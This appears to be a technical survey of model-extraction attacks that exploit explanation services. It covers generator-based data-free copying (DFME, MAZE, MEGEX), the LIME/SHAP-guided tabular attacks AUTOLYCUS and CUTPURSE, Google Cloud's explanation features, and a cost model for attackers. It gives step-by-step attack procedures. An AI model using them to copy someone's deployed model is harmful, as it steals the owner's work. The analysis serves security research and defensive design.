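An attacker may have no images like those in the target's training data. Random noise is a poor substitute. In experiments by Milli and colleagues, copies trained on noise reached only 50 per cent accuracy on CIFAR-10, even when the attacker had the target's gradients. Data-free copying instead uses images from a generator, a neural network that the attacker trains to produce inputs on which the copy and the target disagree.

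Two attacks use generated inputs and only the target's scores. *Data-Free Model Extraction* (Truong, Walls and colleagues, 2020) presents DFME, and *MAZE* (Kariyappa, Prakash and Qureshi, 2020) presents a similar attack developed at the same time. MEGEX, by Miura and colleagues, uses the same scheme but trains the generator with the target's input gradients.

### Searching for disagreement

The generator $G$ turns a vector $z$ of random numbers into an image $x = G(z)$. The attacker sends the image to the target $f$, runs it through the copy $g$, and measures how far apart the answers are. DFME adds up the differences between the raw scores of the $K$ classes:

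$$L(x) = \sum_{k=1}^{K} \lvert f_k(x) - g_k(x) \rvert.$$

The attacker trains the copy to lower $L$ and the generator to raise it, alternating between one generator update and five copy updates in each round. The generated images need not look like anything recognizable. Once the copy matches the target on one kind of image, the generator can raise $L$ more by producing another kind.

MAZE measures disagreement with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much two sets of probabilities differ. Its gradient shrinks as the copy approaches the target, so the generator has little to learn from. When Truong and colleagues replaced their own loss with this measure in DFME, the copy's accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell from 88.1 to 76.7 per cent. Their loss needs raw scores, which they recover by taking the logarithms of the probabilities and subtracting the mean. This works because the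 raw scores of their targets averaged almost exactly zero. Without the subtraction, accuracy was 73.2 per cent.

### The term only the target can supply

To update the generator's weights $\theta_G$, the attacker needs to know how changing them would change $L$. By the chain rule,

$$\nabla_{\theta_G} L = \nabla_x L \cdot \nabla_{\theta_G} G(z).$$

The attacker owns the generator and can compute the second factor with a backward pass. For the loss above, the first factor is

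$$\nabla_x L = \sum_{k=1}^{K} s_k\,\bigl(\nabla f_k(x) - \nabla g_k(x)\bigr),$$

where $s_k$ is $1$ if the target's score for class $k$ is higher than the copy's and $-1$ if it is lower. The attacker can compute $\nabla g_k$ from the copy and $s_k$ from the scores, so the only missing term is the target's input gradient $\nabla f_k$. Updating the copy doesn't require it, because the target's scores don't depend on the copy's weights.

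For an image with two pixels and a model with two classes, suppose the target's raw scores are $(2, -2)$ and the copy's are $(1, -1)$, so $s_1 = 1$ and $s_2 = -1$. The target's gradients for the two classes are $(3, -1)$ and $(-3, 1)$, and the copy's are $(1, 1)$ and $(-1, -1)$. Then $\nabla_x L = (2, -2) - (-2, 2) = (4, -4)$, so the generator should brighten the first pixel and darken the second. If the attacker left out the target's gradients, the result would be $(-2, -2)$, and a small step in that direction would not change $L$.

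DFME and MAZE estimate $\nabla_x L$ from scores. They move the image a small distance $\epsilon$ in a random direction $u$ of length 1, measure the change in $L$, and multiply the direction by it:

$$\nabla_x L \approx \frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m} d\,\frac{L(x + \epsilon u_i) - L(x)}{\epsilon}\,u_i.$$

Here $d$ is the number of input values and $m$ is the number of directions, so each estimate takes $m + 1$ score queries. Both attacks apply the small step just before the generator's last operation, which squeezes pixel values into the valid range, so the target never receives an invalid image.

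With $m = 1$, the estimate is very poor. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 values, and in that many dimensions a random direction is almost perpendicular to the true gradient. The cosine of the angle between them is typically between 0.01 and 0.02, where 1 is a perfect match. But the estimate always points in a direction that increases $L$, which is enough to train the copy. When Truong and colleagues reversed the estimate at random half the time, the copy never exceeded 20 per cent accuracy.

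Using more directions improves the gradient estimate but leaves fewer queries for training the copy. In DFME, the copy receives 71 per cent of the queries with one direction ($m = 1$) and 31 per cent with ten ($m = 10$). DFME needed about 10 million queries to reach 85 per cent accuracy on CIFAR-10 with one direction, and 20 million with ten. Kariyappa and colleagues, however, found that ten directions worked better than one on CIFAR-10, and used ten by default.

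### How MEGEX uses the gradient

If the service returns input gradients, the attacker doesn't need the estimate. A round of MEGEX works as follows:

1. Generate a batch of images and send them to the target, which returns the scores and an input gradient for every class.
2. Compute the copy's scores and gradients for the same images, and combine them with the target's to get $\nabla_x L$.
3. Pass $\nabla_x L$ back through the generator and change its weights to raise $L$.
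4. Generate new images, query the target for scores only, and change the copy's weights to lower $L$. Repeat this step for each update of the copy.

The generator then gets the same update as it would if the attacker held the target's weights. The copy never trains on the gradients, whereas Milli and colleagues train theirs on gradients through a joint loss. An attacker could add that loss by also requesting explanations in step 4, without extra queries.

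Let $N_G$ be the number of generator updates per round and $N_C$ the number of copy updates. For each image in a batch, a score-only attack makes $m + 1$ queries per generator update and one per copy update, whereas MEGEX makes one query per update of either kind. The ratio of the two totals is

$$\frac{N_G + N_C}{N_G(m+1) + N_C}.$$

With $N_G = 1$ and $N_C = 5$, a MEGEX round uses $6/7$ as many queries as a DFME round, where $m = 1$, and $3/8$ as many as a MAZE round, where $m = 10$.

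These counts ignore the size of the answers. MEGEX assumes a gradient for each of the ten classes, or 30,720 numbers for a CIFAR-10 image. The generator's update uses only their signed sum, $\sum_k s_k \nabla f_k$, which has 3,072 entries. A service that explains only the predicted class doesn't reveal that sum. If the service explains probabilities, the attacker also has to divide each map by its class probability, as with softmax models, and rounding could then ruin the maps of unlikely classes.

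### Results on CIFAR-10 and SVHN

In the 2021 preprint, Miura and colleagues attacked a CIFAR-10 classifier that was 95.5 per cent accurate. After 20 million queries, MEGEX produced a copy with 92.3 per cent accuracy, while their reproduction of DFME reached 80.6 per cent. On SVHN, a set of photographs of house numbers, the two attacks did equally well after 2 million queries.

The copies reached 0.98 times the target's accuracy on SVHN and 0.97 times on CIFAR-10. These ratios are from the preprint's results table; the abstract swaps them. The table is right, since the CIFAR-10 copy was 92.3 per cent accurate and its target 95.5 per cent. The SVHN target was 94.8 per cent accurate, so its copy was about 93 per cent accurate.

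SVHN is a poor test of how much gradients help because the choice of inputs hardly matters there. Truong and colleagues made a copy with 84 per cent accuracy by sending the SVHN target model only random images. In a later experiment by Miura and colleagues, an untrained generator did as well on SVHN as any of the trained ones.

A revised version of MEGEX appeared at a workshop in 2024. Oksuz and colleagues report that on CIFAR-10 it reached 81.13 per cent accuracy after 2.5 million queries and 91.61 per cent after 20 million, while the reproduced DFME reached 81.13 per cent after 20 million.

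### From a seventh to a factor of eight

MEGEX reached 81 per cent accuracy with 2.5 million queries, an eighth of the 20 million DFME needed. Each round of MEGEX uses only a seventh fewer queries than a round of DFME, so most of the saving comes from needing about a seventh as many rounds. With batches of 256 images, as in DFME, 2.5 million queries are enough for about 1,600 rounds of MEGEX, and 20 million are enough for about 11,200 rounds of DFME.

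MEGEX needed fewer rounds because each generator update was much better. An exact gradient points directly towards greater disagreement, while DFME's estimate is nearly perpendicular to that direction. A better generator gives the copy more informative images, and MEGEX uses five of every six queries to train the copy. Accuracy rises more slowly late in training, so a moderate lead in accuracy corresponds to a large difference in queries.

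However, the factor of eight depends on a weak baseline. The original DFME reached 88.1 per cent on CIFAR-10 with 20 million queries, about seven points more than the 2024 reproduction. It passed 85 per cent after about 10 million queries, so it must have passed 81 per cent earlier. Compared with the original results, MEGEX reduces the queries needed to reach 81 per cent by at most a factor of four, and its lead at 20 million queries is about 3.5 points instead of 10.5. Results for attacks of this kind are generally hard to reproduce. Truong and colleagues got 45.6 per cent accuracy when they tried to reproduce MAZE on CIFAR-10, while the MAZE paper reports 89.85 per cent with 30 million queries on a different target.

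Kariyappa and colleagues also measured how much exact gradients would improve their own attack, MAZE. They gave the generator the target's true gradient, with budgets between 1.25 and 20 million queries depending on the data set. The copies' accuracy improved by 3.8 per cent on average over four data sets, and at 30 million queries the improvement was negligible. MAZE estimates the gradient from ten directions and repeatedly retrains the copy on stored answers, so it had less to gain than DFME. Exact gradients therefore seem to help most when the budget is small or the score-only attack is poorly tuned.

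### Smoothed and integrated gradients

Services often return processed gradients, and in 2022 Miura and colleagues tested whether these can replace the raw gradient in MEGEX. For SmoothGrad, they substituted the smoothed map for $\nabla f_k$ in the formula. They used noise of 10 per cent of the pixel value range and averaged over 1, 10 or 25 noisy copies. For integrated gradients with a black reference, they estimated the gradient from the explanations of two images, $x$ and $(1+\alpha)x$, with $\alpha = 10^{-8}$. The table shows the results and the number of queries for each data set.

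| Explanation | CIFAR-10, 20 million | Fashion-MNIST, 5 million | SVHN, 1 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw gradient | as good as full access to the target | as good as full access | no better than an untrained generator |
| SmoothGrad, 25 copies | about 60% accuracy | nearly as good as raw | no better than an untrained generator |
| SmoothGrad, 1 or 10 copies | about 40% | nearly as good, slightly worse with 1 copy | no better than an untrained generator |
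| Integrated gradients | about 40% | failed | no better than an untrained generator |

They concluded that harder tasks require more accurate gradients. On Fashion-MNIST they also measured fidelity, which differed little between the methods and was slightly higher than accuracy.

An attacker on CIFAR-10 would have done better to ignore the SmoothGrad maps, since Miura and colleagues' own DFME runs had passed 80 per cent using scores alone. In Milli and colleagues' experiments, by contrast, copies trained on real images learned as much from SmoothGrad as from raw gradients. The likely reason is that training the generator requires the difference between the target's gradient and the copy's. That difference shrinks as the copy improves, but the error from smoothing does not, so it can eventually reverse the direction of the update. DFME's estimate keeps the right sign because it measures the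 change in disagreement directly. An attacker could smooth the copy's gradient in the same way as the target's, so that the two errors largely cancel, but Miura and colleagues did not try this.

The attack's failure on integrated gradients is weaker evidence that these explanations protect a model. Miura and colleagues attribute the failure to the tiny linear pieces of deep networks, and report from earlier work that their method recovered gradients only for networks of up to four layers. But the published formula also omits the division by each pixel's value, so even with exact explanations it would give each gradient entry multiplied by its pixel value. The result has the wrong sign wherever the pixel value is negative.

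The step of $10^{-8}$ is also too small for 32-bit arithmetic, in which $(1+10^{-8})x$ rounds to $x$. If the code used that precision, as most such software does, the two explanations were identical and the target contributed nothing to the generator's update. A corrected attack might do better, but it would still need two explained queries per generator update, so each round would use as many queries as a round of DFME. Oksuz and colleagues report that in the 2024 version both SmoothGrad and integrated gradients were useful on Fashion-MNIST and SVHN, but less effective on CIFAR-10.

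*Explanation-based data-free model extraction attacks*, by Yan and colleagues, instead uses LIME and Grad-CAM, which produces a coarse heat map from a network's last convolutional layer. Neither method supplies a gradient for each pixel. The attack trains on generated images and adds a loss on the explanations. According to Oksuz and colleagues, it beat DFME and another data-free attack, DaST, on CIFAR-10 and SVHN, and simple perturbations of the explanations changed its accuracy by at most 0.65 points. This could mean that the attack tolerates noisy explanations, or that the explanations contribute little to it.

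### Millions of queries

Even with exact gradients, the CIFAR-10 copy needed 2.5 million queries to reach 81 per cent accuracy, which is 50 times the number of images in the CIFAR-10 training set. Oksuz and colleagues caution that results from this many queries don't show that every service returning gradients is easy to copy.

MEGEX used an eighth as many queries as DFME, but its attacker received 64 times as many numbers. About 417,000 of its 2.5 million queries returned gradients. With ten maps per query, these gradients contained 12.8 billion numbers, or 51 gigabytes in 32-bit precision. DFME's 20 million score queries returned 200 million numbers.

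Real images can save more queries than gradients do. Kariyappa and colleagues tested an earlier attack that queries a CIFAR-10 model with the 50,000 training images of CIFAR-100, a related collection of photographs, and trains a copy on the scores. The copy was 82.6 per cent accurate, slightly better than MEGEX's copy after 2.5 million queries, although the two attacks targeted different networks. They also found that 100 images from the target's own training data cut the queries MAZE needed by a factor of 2 to 24.

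Images used to copy a model must resemble its training data. Truong and colleagues copied a CIFAR-10 model to 93.5 per cent accuracy using CIFAR-100 images, but got at most 66.6 per cent with SVHN images and 37.2 per cent with MNIST digits. Data-free attacks therefore matter mainly for models whose training data have no public equivalent, such as rare medical images.

An attacker in that position also has no labelled examples to check the copy against. Truong and colleagues note that their query counts exclude the queries needed to tune the attack's settings, and that accuracy may be sensitive to those settings. A researcher with real test images can choose the settings that produce the best copy, but a data-free attacker would have to guess the settings or compare copies on generated images.

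Larger images are a further obstacle. Zhao, Deng and colleagues (2024), in *Fully Exploiting Every Real Sample*, consider generator-based attacks impractical for high-dimensional inputs because they need too many queries and the generator may collapse into producing nearly identical images. *VidModEx*, a 2025 workshop paper, says that the number of queries needed to estimate gradients often limits such attacks. Released gradients would make those queries unnecessary, and this advantage should grow with image size. For a 224-by-224 colour photograph, an estimate from one random direction is about seven times less aligned with the true gradient than for a CIFAR-10 image. But the MEGEX experiments stop at 32 by 32 pixels, and a better gradient doesn't reduce the number of images the copy needs in each update.

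## Experiments with LIME and SHAP on tabular models

An attacker can also use an explanation only to choose the next input to send. Most experiments of this kind use tabular models, which take one row of a table, such as a loan application or a patient record. Many of these models are decision trees, whose output changes in steps, so their input gradient is zero almost everywhere. LIME and SHAP can still explain them because both need only the model's outputs.

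### What LIME returns

Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, introduced LIME, which explains one prediction by fitting a simple linear model around it. The method removes parts of the input at random, for example words from a text or patches from an image, and gets the model's output for each altered version $z$. A vector $z'$ of ones and zeros records which parts remain. LIME then looks for the linear function $g$ that minimises

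$$\sum_{z} \pi_x(z)\,\bigl(f(z) - g(z')\bigr)^2, \qquad \pi_x(z) = e^{-D(x,z)^2/\sigma^2}.$$

The factor $\pi_x(z)$ gives more weight to versions closer to the original input $x$, as measured by the distance $D$. To keep the explanation short, LIME selects a few parts and reports only their coefficients in $g$.

A number such as income can't be present or absent, so for tables the LIME software sorts the values of each numerical feature into bins, by default four with edges at the quartiles of the training data. For each explanation, the software draws 5,000 altered rows, and the vector $z'$ records which features of a row are still in their original bins. The software returns a list of bins with their weights.

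Garreau and von Luxburg, in *Looking Deeper into Tabular LIME* (2020), derived explicit formulas for these weights and proved that they depend only on which bins the input falls into. For a linear model the formula is short, because LIME draws each feature independently of the others. Apart from sampling noise, the weight for feature $i$ is

$$w_i\,(a_{\text{in}} - a_{\text{out}}),$$

where $a_{\text{in}}$ is the feature's average value inside the input's bin and $a_{\text{out}}$ is its average value in the other three.

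Suppose the lender's service explains the raw score, in which income has a weight of 2. The bin edges for income are 0.4, 0.8 and 1.2, and the average incomes in the four bins are 0.2, 0.6, 1.0 and 1.6. The overall average is 0.85, and LIME and SHAP return the following.

| Applicant's income | SHAP | LIME |
|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | −0.3 | 0.4 < income ≤ 0.8: −0.67 |
| 1.0 | 0.3 | 0.8 < income ≤ 1.2: 0.4 |
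| 1.1 | 0.5 | 0.8 < income ≤ 1.2: 0.4 |
| 1.3 | 0.9 | income > 1.2: 2.0 |

The SHAP value changes with every change in income, while the LIME weight stays the same within a bin. But LIME also returns the edges of the bin, and an attacker can use an edge as the next income to try. A SHAP value doesn't provide a specific income to try next.

### AUTOLYCUS

Oksuz, Halimi and Ayday (2023), in *AUTOLYCUS*, built an attack on this idea. They assume that the attacker knows the type of the target model, the range of each feature and a few example inputs. The service returns only the predicted class and an explanation. The attack works as follows:

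1. Put the example inputs, called seeds, in a queue. The main experiments used one seed per class with LIME and five with SHAP.
2. Send the first input in the queue and store it with its predicted class.
3. Take the $k$ features that the explanation ranks highest, usually three.
4. Make new inputs that each change one of these features. With LIME, the new value lies just beyond an edge of the bin. With SHAP, the feature goes up or down by a fixed step, roughly one standard deviation.
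5. Add the new inputs to the end of the queue and return to step 2 until the query budget runs out.

The attacker then trains a copy of the same type on the stored inputs and classes. Limiting the number of inputs per class keeps common classes from using up the budget.

One example comes from Crop, a data set that matches soil and weather measurements to 17 crops. For a row with humidity 91.71, LIME ranked humidity, potassium and phosphorus highest, and the attack produced a new row with humidity 88.49, which is 0.01 past the bin edge. With SHAP and a step of 10, the attack raised potassium from 9 to 19 and discarded the alternative, −1, as impossible.

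On Breast Cancer, a dataset of 569 patient records with 30 features, SHAP-based copies of a logistic regression agreed with the target model on 99.2 per cent of test records after 100 queries. On Adult, a dataset of census records, copies of a decision tree reached 93.7 per cent agreement after 1,000 queries, while an exact attack needed 18,323 queries to rebuild the whole tree.

The comparison with exact attacks is weak for logistic regression. Oksuz and colleagues found no published query count for an equation-solving attack on the Breast Cancer data set. They guessed that it lay between 644 and 1,485, the counts for two other data sets, and concluded that their attack used 6.4 times fewer queries. In their 2026 survey, they accept that no such ratio can be established. A two-class logistic regression on 30 features has 31 parameters, so 31 precise scores are enough to solve for them.

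But AUTOLYCUS doesn't need scores, so it is fairer to compare it with attacks that use labels. The best label-only attack of Tramèr and colleagues took 827 queries on average for models with about 41 parameters, which is about 625 when scaled to 31 parameters. By that estimate, AUTOLYCUS would need about a sixth as many queries. However, it also started from ten real patient records, and Oksuz and colleagues note that a copy trained on those records alone was already fairly accurate on this data set.

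AUTOLYCUS failed on images. When LIME and SHAP treat every pixel as a separate feature, all pixels get about the same importance, so the ranking cannot guide the attack. The original LIME avoids this problem by explaining patches of similar pixels, but AUTOLYCUS would need a different way of changing its inputs to use patches. Results for small neural networks on tabular data were mixed. With 100 queries, some copies of a network trained on the Breast Cancer data set agreed with it almost perfectly, but on the Mushroom data set, extra queries guided by LIME hardly improved the copies.

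One of the defences tested, adding random noise to LIME's bin edges, made the attack on Crop stronger because the queries became more varied. This suggests that the attack did not need the exact edges.

### Testing the ranking and the bin edges separately

AUTOLYCUS combines a way of generating queries, a ranking of features and, with LIME, a set of bin edges. Its evaluation compared the whole attack with other attacks and with a copy trained on the seeds alone, so these comparisons can't show how much the explanations contributed. Magara and colleagues therefore replaced one part at a time and kept the rest fixed.

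The experiments used six data sets. Crop, Breast Cancer and Pendigits, a set of pen-drawn digits, have only continuous features. Adult has three continuous features out of eleven, while Mushroom and Nursery, a set of applications to nursery schools, have only categorical ones. Five types of model were attacked on each data set: logistic regression, naive Bayes, nearest neighbours, decision trees and random forests. For each of the 30 combinations, the data were split in ten different ways and a new target was trained on each split. The budget was 1,000 queries, or 100 for Breast Cancer.

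Magara and colleagues also reported the average agreement across the copies trained in each attack. The original evaluation reported only the copy that agreed best with the target on the test data, which makes the attack look better than an attacker could expect. When Magara and colleagues reran the attack on Breast Cancer with LIME and one seed per class, copies of the logistic regression agreed with their targets on only 62.6 per cent of test records. The original 99.2 per cent came from SHAP and five seeds per class, so the two figures aren't directly comparable, but they show how much the result depends on the setup.

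Their first experiment replaced the three top-ranked features with three chosen at random. Across the 30 combinations, using the SHAP ranking instead of random choice changed fidelity by an average of −0.16 points (95 per cent interval −1.77 to +1.35). For LIME, the average change was −0.64 points (−2.53 to +1.18). Results varied widely between combinations. On Mushroom, the SHAP ranking raised fidelity by 9.8 points for decision trees and lowered it by 11.2 points for logistic regression, and they found no rule that predicts which models benefit.

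A likely reason is that a ranking shows which features matter most at one input rather than where the copy is least accurate. For a linear model the attacker needs every weight, and repeatedly changing the same few features gives little information about the others. Oksuz and colleagues saw an extreme case of this on the Adult dataset. When they changed only the top feature, the copy's agreement with a logistic regression never exceeded 77 per cent, however many queries they sent.

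In the second experiment, the control attack moved each chosen feature up or down by one unit from its current value, and the other attack moved it one unit beyond LIME's bin edges. Using the edges raised fidelity by 6.66 points on average, with an interval from 2.70 to 11.14. The gain was largest on Crop, at 15 to 41 points depending on the type of model. The edges have no real meaning for categorical features, because the order of the categories is arbitrary.

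Part of this gain probably comes from the length of the jump. A one-unit step is tiny for a feature such as rainfall, which was 101 in the Crop example, so the control attack sent many nearly identical rows. A jump to the edge of a quartile reaches new parts of the input space and may cross a decision boundary, even though the edge is unrelated to the boundary.

### Bin edges that the attacker can compute

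LIME's default bin edges are the 25th, 50th and 75th percentiles of the training data, so they don't depend on the model. Anyone with similar data can estimate them. *Explaining the Explainer* (2020), an earlier analysis of LIME, reports that with 500 training rows the edges are very close to the quartiles of the underlying distribution.

Magara and colleagues tested such a substitute in the 12 combinations where bin edges had clearly helped, using quartiles the attacker computed from a separate tenth of the data set. On average, the service's own edges did 0.71 points worse than the attacker's (interval −1.51 to +0.01). On Crop, edges computed from one example per class were enough, adding 40.7 points for logistic regression compared with 40.9 for the service's edges. On Pendigits, one example per class gave 12.9 of the 18.6 points.

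LIME can also use labels to make bins, by fitting a small decision tree to each feature. An attacker can imitate these bins by using the target's predictions on the seeds as labels. With two seeds per class, the difference between the service's bin edges and the attacker's ranged from −2.7 to +3.7 points, with no consistent direction.

The attacker's substitute was worse when the seeds covered only some of the classes. When the attacker had examples of only 6 of the 17 crops or 4 of the 10 digits, the service's edges were better than the attacker's own in all eight combinations tested, by 5.41 points on average. With 11 crops or 7 digits, the advantage was only 1.18 points. Even with 6 crops or 4 digits, the attacker's own edges added about 20 points compared with using no edges.

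In this situation, LIME reveals new information to the attacker about the distribution of the training data, but not about the model. Restricting only the seeds to the smaller set of classes lowered fidelity by 20.2 points, while restricting only the data used for the edges lowered it by only 1.3.

### CUTPURSE, an attack without explanations

If the ranking doesn't help and the attacker can compute the edges, an attack should do as well without any explanations. Magara and colleagues built one, called CUTPURSE, which starts by computing quartiles from the attacker's own data and then runs in three phases:

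1. **Variety.** It mixes and alters the seeds to produce new rows, and sends up to 15 that are far from one another but still close to the seeds.
2. **Boundary search.** It takes up to ten pairs of seeds that the target assigned to different classes. For each pair it starts from a mixture of the two rows and halves the distance between this mixture and one of them eight times, which places queries close to a decision boundary.
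3. **Expansion.** It continues as AUTOLYCUS does, but with randomly chosen features and its own bin edges.

The table shows average fidelity over all 30 combinations. All five attacks had the same budget and seeds.

| Attack | Features to change | Bin edges | Fidelity |
|---|---|---|---|
| No explanations | random | none | 68.8% |
| AUTOLYCUS without edges | LIME's ranking | none | 69.6% |
| AUTOLYCUS | LIME's ranking | from the service | 76.3% |
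| AUTOLYCUS with its explanations replaced | random | attacker's own | 76.8% |
| CUTPURSE | random | attacker's own | 80.1% |

On the four data sets with continuous features, CUTPURSE beat AUTOLYCUS by 6.93 points (interval 4.04 to 9.92). It beat the version of AUTOLYCUS without bin edges by 16.3 points, so hiding the edges while still returning LIME's weights would not protect the model. On the two categorical data sets, CUTPURSE was 2.5 points worse than AUTOLYCUS.

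CUTPURSE's lead of about 7 points over AUTOLYCUS partly reflects a different step size. CUTPURSE scales its steps to the range of each feature, while AUTOLYCUS with LIME moves by one unit. On continuous features, the lead was 5.5 points when both used scaled steps and 4.0 when both used unit steps. When AUTOLYCUS used whichever rule suited it better in each combination, CUTPURSE still led by 3.3 points. CUTPURSE needs a reasonable number of queries. With 100 queries it sometimes did worse than AUTOLYCUS because its first two phases used up to 55 of them.

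### The same values as equations

Magara and colleagues used attributions only to choose features. They didn't test whether an attacker could use the attribution values to set step sizes, divide the budget between inputs or solve for parameters. They limited their conclusions to the default settings of LIME and SHAP on tabular models and didn't extend them to neural networks, inputs with many features or other explanation methods.

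Their result therefore doesn't conflict with the exact recoveries from attributions. Learning which three of 30 features were chosen gives the attacker at most 12 bits, because there are 4,060 possible choices. A SHAP answer for the same input contains 30 numbers. If the service explains the raw score of a logistic regression, the attacker can compute all 30 weights from two such answers for inputs that differ in every feature, so the SHAP values are enough to copy the model even though ranking the features by them didn't help.

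An attacker can also use LIME weights to recover the model's weights. In the lender's example, the attacker divides the LIME weight of 0.4 by 0.2, the difference between the average incomes inside and outside the bin, and gets the true weight of 2. The averages come from the same kind of data as the quartiles. By a rough calculation, sampling noise would cause an error of at least a few per cent in each weight. The method works only if the service explains the raw score, but by default the LIME software explains probabilities and lists only ten features.

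When a service explains probabilities, the attacker can use the probabilities themselves. In Magara and colleagues' experiments, the target returned class probabilities with every label, but the attacks trained their copies only on the labels. For a logistic regression with $d$ features, $d+1$ precise scores are enough to solve for the model. The table compares this approach with CUTPURSE's copies of logistic regressions on the three data sets with only continuous features.

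| Data set | Features | CUTPURSE | Scores needed for an exact copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crop | 7 | 91.6% after 1,000 queries | 8 |
| Pendigits | 16 | 86.1% after 1,000 queries | 17 |
| Breast Cancer | 30 | 78.0% after 100 queries | 31 |

Naive Bayes models are open to a similar attack. They multiply one factor per feature, so the logarithm of the ratio between two class probabilities is a sum of one curve per feature. In the common Gaussian version, each curve is a parabola, and $2d+1$ precise scores determine all of them. Crop would therefore take 15 queries, whereas CUTPURSE reached 75.4 per cent on it after 1,000. Three SHAP explanations of that logarithm would be enough, because each gives one point on every parabola. However, naive Bayes often returns probabilities extremely close to 0 or 1, so rounding could spoil either method.

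Decision trees, random forests and nearest-neighbour models generally have no such additive form, so the recovery formulas for SHAP don't apply to them and the choice of queries matters more. On Crop, CUTPURSE's copies of these models agreed with their targets on 89.9, 91.3 and 63.1 per cent of test rows, respectively.

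## Explanation services in use and the cost of copying

Most of the copies described so far are of models that researchers trained for their own experiments. The risk to the owner of a commercial model depends on what its service returns, who can call it and what each answer costs. Google publishes much of this information for its cloud platform, where companies host their own models.

### What Google's services return

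Developers who deploy a model on Google Cloud can turn on Vertex Explainable AI, which returns an explanation with each prediction. Google Cloud's *Introduction to Vertex Explainable AI* lists three methods for scoring input features. Sampled Shapley estimates SHAP values from random orderings of the features and works for any model. Integrated gradients works for differentiable models, such as neural networks. XRAI, meant for photographs, computes integrated gradients from a black and a white reference image, then ranks small regions of the photograph by their attributions.

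None of the three returns a raw input gradient. The feature can also return examples instead of scores, listing the inputs, usually from the training set, that the model treats as most similar to the submitted one. These examples don't contain derivatives, but they would give an attacker real images like those used to train the target. In the MAZE experiments, 100 such images at least halved the number of queries.

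The developer sets how much computation goes into each explanation. Google Cloud allows 1 to 100 steps for integrated gradients and suggests 50, and allows 1 to 50 orderings for sampled Shapley and suggests 25. The reference input is all zeros, or a black image, unless the developer picks another. Each explanation includes an estimate of its approximation error, and Google Cloud notes that more steps or orderings might reduce this error. The sender of a request can override some settings, including the reference and the number of steps. A developer who forwards requests from outsiders should lock these settings, since an attacker who chooses the reference doesn't have to guess it.

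BigQuery ML, which trains and runs models inside Google's data warehouse, has its own explanation functions. According to Google Cloud's *BigQuery Explainable AI overview*, these functions use exact SHAP values or a faster approximation for tree-based models, and integrated gradients for neural networks. For linear and logistic regression, each attribution is the feature's weight times its standardized value, which is the linear SHAP formula for features with mean zero.

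In a worked example from Google Cloud, a regression model predicts a taxi tip of about 11.08 dollars. The average tip is about 6.18 dollars, and the attributions account for the remaining 4.89, including 2.54 from the total fare. For classifiers, Google Cloud's *The ML.EXPLAIN_PREDICT function* lists the predicted class, its probability as a 64-bit number and an array of the top feature attributions. Rounding probabilities to two or three decimals weakened the equation-solving attacks of Tramèr and colleagues. A 64-bit number can hold many more digits, although a model may compute the probability in lower precision.

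Google Cloud deprecated Vertex Explainable AI on 16 March 2026 and will shut it down on 16 March 2027. Developers can use it until then, but it will get no new features. Google recommends the open-source SHAP and LIME software as alternatives. Developers who switch will run the explainer themselves and decide how many features to show, how much to round the values and whether outsiders see the result.

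### Who can ask for an explanation

Google presents these explanations mainly as a tool for model developers, who use them to find errors in their data or drop unimportant features. Developers have no reason to copy a model they already hold, and in BigQuery ML they can read a linear model's weights with a separate function. Outsiders normally see an explanation only if the developer's application passes it on, and the developer can disable explanations for an endpoint when deploying the model.

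Milli and colleagues studied a different situation, in which anyone could send any input and receive its gradient. They called this explanation service hypothetical, and Google's documented methods don't match it. *Privacy Risks and Preservation Methods in Explainable Artificial Intelligence* reports that researchers have demonstrated attacks on explanation methods that commercial systems use, and that many machine-learning platforms offer feature-based explanations. But a successful laboratory attack on a method doesn't show that outsiders can reach the same method on a running service.

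The survey by Oksuz and colleagues, which covers research up to August 2026, describes no theft of a commercial model through its explanations. This is weak evidence that none has happened, because the survey collects academic attacks, and a company that discovered such a theft might not disclose it.

The survey includes one attack tested on explanation services from Google, Microsoft and IBM, but it targets customers rather than models. The attacker sends inputs to the service to learn how features relate to Shapley values, then obtains another customer's explanation report and uses it to infer that person's private features. Limiting the number of requests doesn't protect a report that someone has already leaked or shared.

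### What an explanation costs the provider

According to *Agent Platform pricing*, Google Cloud charges for machine time, not for each explanation. Explanations cost the same per hour as predictions but take longer, so heavy use can cause more machines to start and raise the bill. For one kind of forecasting model, explanations by time-series decomposition cost nothing extra.

The price of an explanation relative to a prediction therefore depends mostly on how many times the service runs the model. As a rough rule, a backward pass takes twice as long as the forward pass that produces a prediction. The table applies this rule to a network with 784 inputs and ten classes, and its last two rows use Google's suggested settings. Each explanation covers one class unless noted otherwise. Sampled Shapley adds the features one at a time in each ordering, and each addition requires another prediction.

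| Answer | Work, in predictions | Numbers returned, with scores | Numbers per prediction's worth of work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scores | 1 | 10 | 10 |
| Gradient | 3 | 794 | 265 |
| Gradients for all ten classes | 21 | 7,850 | 374 |
| Integrated gradients, 50 steps | 150 | 794 | 5 |
| Sampled Shapley, 25 orderings | 19,600 | 794 | 0.04 |

Gradients take the least computation of these explanations and are the most useful for copying a model. A provider that charged in proportion to its costs would charge three times as much for a gradient as for a prediction, and thousands of times as much for a SHAP explanation of the same image. Grouping pixels into 49 blocks reduces the computation for sampled Shapley values to about 1,200 predictions, but the explanation then has only 49 attributions.

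Linear models are an exception. Their SHAP values take one multiplication per feature, about the same work as a prediction. They therefore need the least compute to explain, and they also leak the most about their parameters.

The difference in dollars between methods can be small. Google charges $1.375 an hour to deploy one of its automatically trained image classifiers. If a prediction takes 20 milliseconds, one machine can make 180,000 an hour, at 0.8 cents per thousand. Integrated gradients with 50 steps would take three seconds per image and cost $1.15 per thousand. The developer pays for a deployed model even when nobody uses it, about $990 for a 30-day month, so answering an extra request on an idle machine costs nothing more. This makes it tempting to include explanations for free.

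### When explanations make copying cheaper

An attacker's total cost can be written as

$$C = Q(p + a) + T + P(Q)\,L.$$

Here $Q$ is the number of queries, $p$ is the price per query, $a$ is the cost of obtaining one input, and $T$ is the cost of training the copy. $P(Q)$ is the probability that the provider notices the copying, and $L$ is the attacker's loss if it does.

Suppose explanations reduce the number of queries an attacker needs by a factor of $S$, and a query with an explanation costs $r$ times as much as one without. Considering only the price of queries, the attacker saves money if $S > r$. If $r = 10$, a 100-fold reduction in queries cuts the bill to a tenth, while a tenfold reduction leaves it unchanged.

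The table applies this rule to the savings reported in earlier sections. Each entry is the cost of the queries with explanations as a percentage of their cost with scores alone.

| Saving in queries | Same price | 10 times the price | 150 times the price |
|---|---|---|---|
| 784-fold (logistic regression on MNIST) | 0.1% | 1.3% | 19% |
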